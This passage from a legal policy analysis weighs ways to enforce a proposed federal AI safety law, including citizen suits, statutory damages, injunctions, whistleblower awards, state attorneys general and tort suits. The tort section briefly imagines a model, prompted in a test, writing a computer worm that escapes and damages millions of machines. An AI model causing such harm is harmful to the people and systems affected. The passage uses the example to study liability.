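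The weakness is that total damages depend on the number of plaintiffs. If each plaintiff received $1,000, it would take 7,700 of them to cancel the developer's $7.7 million gain, and 77,000 if the developer thought it had only a one in ten chance of paying. A missing framework might frustrate only a dozen researchers, while a break-in that exposed a million people's passwords could cost $1 billion. Congress has limited such totals before. The Truth in Lending Act caps statutory damages in a class action over a lender's disclosures at the lesser of $1 million or 1 percent of the lender's net worth.

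The Constitution's guarantee of due process limits how far a statute can raise the sum for each person. In *St. Louis, Iron Mountain & Southern Railway v. Williams* (1919), an Arkansas railway had overcharged two sisters 66 cents each, and the Supreme Court upheld awards of $75 each. The Court said it would strike down an award only if the amount was wholly disproportionate to the offence and obviously unreasonable. In *Wakefield v. ViSalus* (2022), the Ninth Circuit told a trial judge to apply that test to $925 million in statutory damages for 1.85 million automated calls. An award of $1 million a day to one researcher would probably fail the test. Statutory damages therefore suit incidents with many victims, and officials would still have to punish developers for missing documents.

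### How much control to leave the government

The Clean Water Act, the Clean Air Act and the False Claims Act give the government different amounts of control over private suits.

| | Clean Water Act | Clean Air Act | False Claims Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | 60 days, to the polluter, the EPA and the state | The same | The relator files under seal, and the government has at least 60 days to decide |
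| Government case that blocks a private one | A civil or criminal case in court; an administrative penalty case blocks the private claim for penalties, and in some circuits the whole suit | A civil case in court | A civil suit or administrative penalty case over the same allegations |
| Settlement | Federal officials get 45 days to review a proposed consent decree | The same | The Attorney General must consent in writing, though courts disagree about how long that power lasts |
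| Dismissal over the plaintiff's objection | No express power | No express power | Yes, after the relator has had the chance of a hearing |
| Effect of the judgment on the United States | No clause | Not binding unless the United States joined the case | Binding |

A consent decree is a settlement that a judge turns into a court order. The 45-day rule gives officials time to object to a proposed decree before the judge decides whether to approve it. In an AI case, the rule could stop an advocacy group from settling a $149 million claim in return for a donation to its own research programme, one of the abuses that worried Justice Scalia. It would do little to help a president who opposed the suit itself.

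The diligent prosecution rule gives officials some control even over private suits that began first, because a settlement can end them. In *Atlantic States Legal Foundation v. Eastman Kodak* (1991), New York State settled with Kodak after an environmental group had sued. The Second Circuit held that the group's suit could proceed only if there was a realistic prospect that the violations covered by the settlement would continue. An attorney general who did not act during the notice period could therefore still end a private suit by settling, but only if the settlement made the developer comply.

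A drafter should copy the Clean Air Act clause under which a citizen's judgment does not bind the United States, so that the Attorney General can still sue the same company over the same breach. This helps with the Article II objection because it supports the view that the citizen is pursuing her own claim rather than disposing of the government's. A developer would fairly object to paying twice, so the clause should also require the second court to subtract any penalty the first imposed.

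Giving the government the power to dismiss private suits, as the False Claims Act does, would be the surest answer to the Article II objection. It would not resolve the standing objection, and it would remove most of the deterrence whenever the administration sided with the developer, as Brook Jackson's case against Pfizer illustrates. Congress might allow dismissal only for good cause, but after *Slaughter* the justices may regard that as another improper limit on the president. It would be safer to let the government dismiss any suit but require the Attorney General to publish the reasons, so that the president would have to justify protecting a company that had skipped its safety tests.

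A better compromise would let the government take over or end the claim for penalties, while the plaintiff kept her own claims for damages and a court order. Congress rejected such a power for air pollution suits in 1990, when the constitutional risk looked smaller. The department's constitutional argument in Mississippi concerns penalties, so a court that accepted it would have little reason to strike down a clause that gave the government control of the penalty claim.

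An AI statute could also allow private suits without a veto but give the Attorney General the power to dismiss them if a final judgment holds a veto necessary. Plaintiffs would then keep a weaker right to sue instead of losing it altogether. Congress used a similar fallback in 1985, when it gave the comptroller general a role in automatic budget cuts and included a backup procedure in case the courts struck down the main one. The Supreme Court did so in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), and the backup took effect.

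### Court orders without penalties

If Congress removed the private claim for money and let injured people seek only an injunction, the president would have little ground to object, since courts issued injunctions long before citizen-suit clauses existed.

The plaintiff must, however, face a continuing or future harm. In *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983), police officers had choked an unresisting motorist until he lost consciousness. The Supreme Court held that he could not obtain an order against chokeholds because he had not shown that officers were likely to choke him again. The company whose servers the model attacked would have the same difficulty unless the developer was about to release another untested model. A researcher waiting for a missing framework would not have this difficulty, because that harm is continuing.

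The court might issue only a narrow order. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court held that federal judges should not issue injunctions broader than the plaintiffs need for complete relief. A developer could argue that it should only have to email the researcher a copy of the document, not publish it. She could answer that a study is worth little if its readers cannot check the source. A statute that gives her the right to a published document would strengthen that answer.

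A developer that loses such a case only has to do what the law already required, so the deterrent is slight. Two clauses would strengthen it. One would let the judge set a daily fine in advance for disobeying the order. The other would let the judge award lawyers' fees whenever appropriate, as the Clean Air Act does, instead of only to a "prevailing party". In *Buckhannon v. West Virginia* (2001), the Supreme Court held that a plaintiff is not a prevailing party, and so cannot recover fees, when the defendant gives in before any judgment. Under the Clean Air Act's wording, a developer that published its framework just before judgment could still have to pay the researcher's lawyers.

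### Awards to insiders

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pays people for information but files the lawsuits itself. When someone's original information leads to a case with sanctions above $1 million, the SEC gives that person between 10 and 30 percent of the money it collects. It awarded more than $2.2 billion to 444 people between 2011 and the end of fiscal 2024, the National Law Review reports. The awards come from a fund financed by lawbreakers' payments, which held $318.5 million at the end of fiscal 2025, according to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026).

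Such a programme raises neither objection. The government sues over a breach of its own laws and the insider is a paid witness, so she needs no injury and exercises no government power. She also knows about breaches that outsiders cannot see. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) cites research crediting whistleblowers with uncovering 40 percent of fraud in other industries, against 16.5 percent for internal audits. Skipped safety tests are at least as hard to spot from outside as fraud.

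The programme is only as effective as the agency that runs it. In fiscal 2025 the SEC received about 27,000 tips, roughly 12,000 of them from two people, and awarded just over $60 million to 48 individuals. In fiscal 2026 it awarded more than $158 million to 65 people, according to the National Law Review's *2026 SEC Enforcement Results*. But enforcement actions had fallen from 784 in fiscal 2023 to 348. Awards usually come well after the cases they are based on, so this drop will probably reduce future awards.

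An AI agency might be even less active, given the administration's preference for voluntary safeguards. In September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord that promised internal controls and independent auditors (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). If an agency prefers voluntary accords to lawsuits, insiders will earn nothing by writing to it.

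Congress would also have to lower the SEC's threshold for awards, perhaps to $100,000. The SEC pays an award only when the penalty exceeds $1 million, and a single violation of the example statute carries at most that amount. At the rate the judge applied at Baytown in 2017, an incident report ten days late would bring a penalty of $350,000 and no award. A framework published 149 days late would bring a penalty of $5.2 million and an award of between $522,000 and $1.56 million for the insider. That is roughly one to three years' pay for an Anthropic engineer, based on the self-reported median of $557,000 that Ganz and Koch quote. Even with a lower threshold, the award might not make up for a lost career.

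That makes protection from retaliation at least as important as the award. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he risked nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would forbid AI companies to punish whistleblowers. It covers reports of a "substantial and specific" danger even when nobody has broken a law. California's SB 53 protects safety warnings only if they concern a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. A worker who won under Grassley's bill could get her job back, double back pay with interest, and compensation. She would not receive an award for her report,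 and the company would not pay a civil penalty for retaliating.

Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, want to add a penalty of up to 1 percent of the company's worldwide annual revenue. For a developer with $40 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $400 million, 400 times the maximum for a single safety violation under the example statute. They also point out that the bill does not cover researchers at outside organisations that test models without a contract to work for the developer. Nor does it cover reports that a company has broken a state AI law, unless the report also concerns such a danger. Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered almost the same text in June as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In late September Grassley tried to pass the act by unanimous consent, but it was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's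 *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

### State attorneys general

Congress can also let state officials enforce its laws. Under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998, a state attorney general may sue a website operator on behalf of the state's residents, must normally notify the Federal Trade Commission first, and cannot sue a company over a violation that the commission is already pursuing in court. The FRONTIER Act follows the same pattern but adds civil penalties.

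States find standing easier to establish than private plaintiffs do. In *Alfred L. Snapp & Son v. Puerto Rico* (1982), Puerto Rico accused Virginia apple growers of breaking federal labour law by turning away Puerto Rican workers in favour of foreign ones. The Supreme Court treated Puerto Rico like a state and let it sue for an order protecting its residents, though only a few hundred jobs were at stake. A state would have a similar argument against a developer whose models endangered its people. The justices have since grown warier of state plaintiffs, but mostly in suits against the federal government. The FRONTIER Act should let states keep the penalties they win, which would settle any doubt about redress.

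Article II is a greater worry. The Brady Act of 1993 required local police chiefs to check the backgrounds of handgun buyers. The Supreme Court struck down that requirement in *Printz v. United States* (1997), mainly to protect the states, but also because thousands of local officers would have carried out a federal programme without meaningful presidential control. State attorneys general would volunteer, so the states would have little reason to object, but the president still could because he can neither appoint nor fire them. However, they answer to voters or to other elected officials, so the remark in *TransUnion* about unaccountable plaintiffs does not apply to them.

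The July text shows how a bill can give the president influence over a state's suit without a veto. It lets the US Attorney General intervene, and it pauses the state's case while a federal suit over the same violations is pending. The state's case resumes if a court dismisses the federal suit without a binding decision on the merits. A president therefore could not protect a favoured developer by suing it and then dropping the case, though a binding settlement on easy terms would probably work. A developer could attack this arrangement much as xAI attacked the Clean Air Act, because the federal government cannot dismiss the state's suit.

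State enforcers who opt in receive the confidential incident reports, so they could spot a late one without relying on newspapers. Congress could not easily give private plaintiffs this advantage. With fifty states, at least one attorney general is also much more likely to act than a single federal agency is.

### Suits after the harm

Ordinary tort law, under which people sue those who have injured them, already applies to AI developers and needs no private right of action. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, imagine a company whose researchers prompt a model to write a computer worm during a test. The worm escapes and damages millions of machines, and the company may be liable if it did not take reasonable precautions. The company whose servers the model attacked could bring a similar suit, and neither constitutional objection would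 bar it.

A safety statute would make such a suit easier to win. Courts often treat the breach of a law as strong or even conclusive evidence of negligence, but only if the law was meant to prevent the kind of harm that followed. The FRONTIER Act concerns risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident, so a developer could argue that a $3 million break-in is not the sort of harm Congress had in mind. Congress could prevent this argument by adding a sentence that makes a breach evidence of negligence in any suit over injury or property damage that the model caused.

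Tort suits cannot replace penalties, because nobody can sue over a missing framework until someone is harmed. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that victims may not know that an AI model was involved, that cases can take years, and that a company cannot pay more than it owns. A developer worth $100 billion has no more financial reason to prevent a $1 trillion disaster than a $100 billion one. They conclude that policymakers who had to choose between regulation and tort law should probably choose regulation.

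### The designs compared

In this table, "holding" means the Supreme Court or an appeals court has decided the point, usually under another statute. "Inference" means the entry applies such rulings, or penalty calculations, to a law that no such court has considered.

| Design | Standing | Article II | Deterrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example statute: any person, penalty to the Treasury | Fails without a personal injury (holding) | Doubtful (inference) | Large penalties, few eligible plaintiffs (inference) |
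| Only people who asked for the document or were hurt | Passes if going without the document had a consequence (holding); a bare refusal may not be enough (circuits disagree) | Somewhat safer (inference) | Little lost for missing documents, much for harmless lapses (inference) |
| Daily penalties until the developer repairs the breach | Passes for an injured plaintiff while the breach continues (holding) | Riskier as the total grows (inference) | Strong (inference) |
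| Statutory damages to the plaintiff | Passes with a concrete injury, even for a past breach (holding) | Probably safe (inference) | Weak for missing documents, strong for incidents with many victims (inference) |
| Government may take over or dismiss | Unchanged (inference) | Safe for relators in the Fifth Circuit (holding); probably safe for citizen suits (inference) | Weak if officials side with the developer (inference) |
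| Injunctions only | Needs a continuing or likely breach (holding) | Probably safe (inference) | Weak without fines and fees (inference) |
| Whistleblower awards | The government has standing (holding) | Safe (inference) | Depends on the agency (inference) |
| State attorneys general | Passes for orders protecting residents (holding); probably passes for penalties (inference) | Open to challenge (inference) | Good if any state is willing (inference) |
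| Tort suits | Passes for people already harmed (holding) | No objection, because state law governs (holding) | Only after harm, and only up to the developer's assets (inference) |
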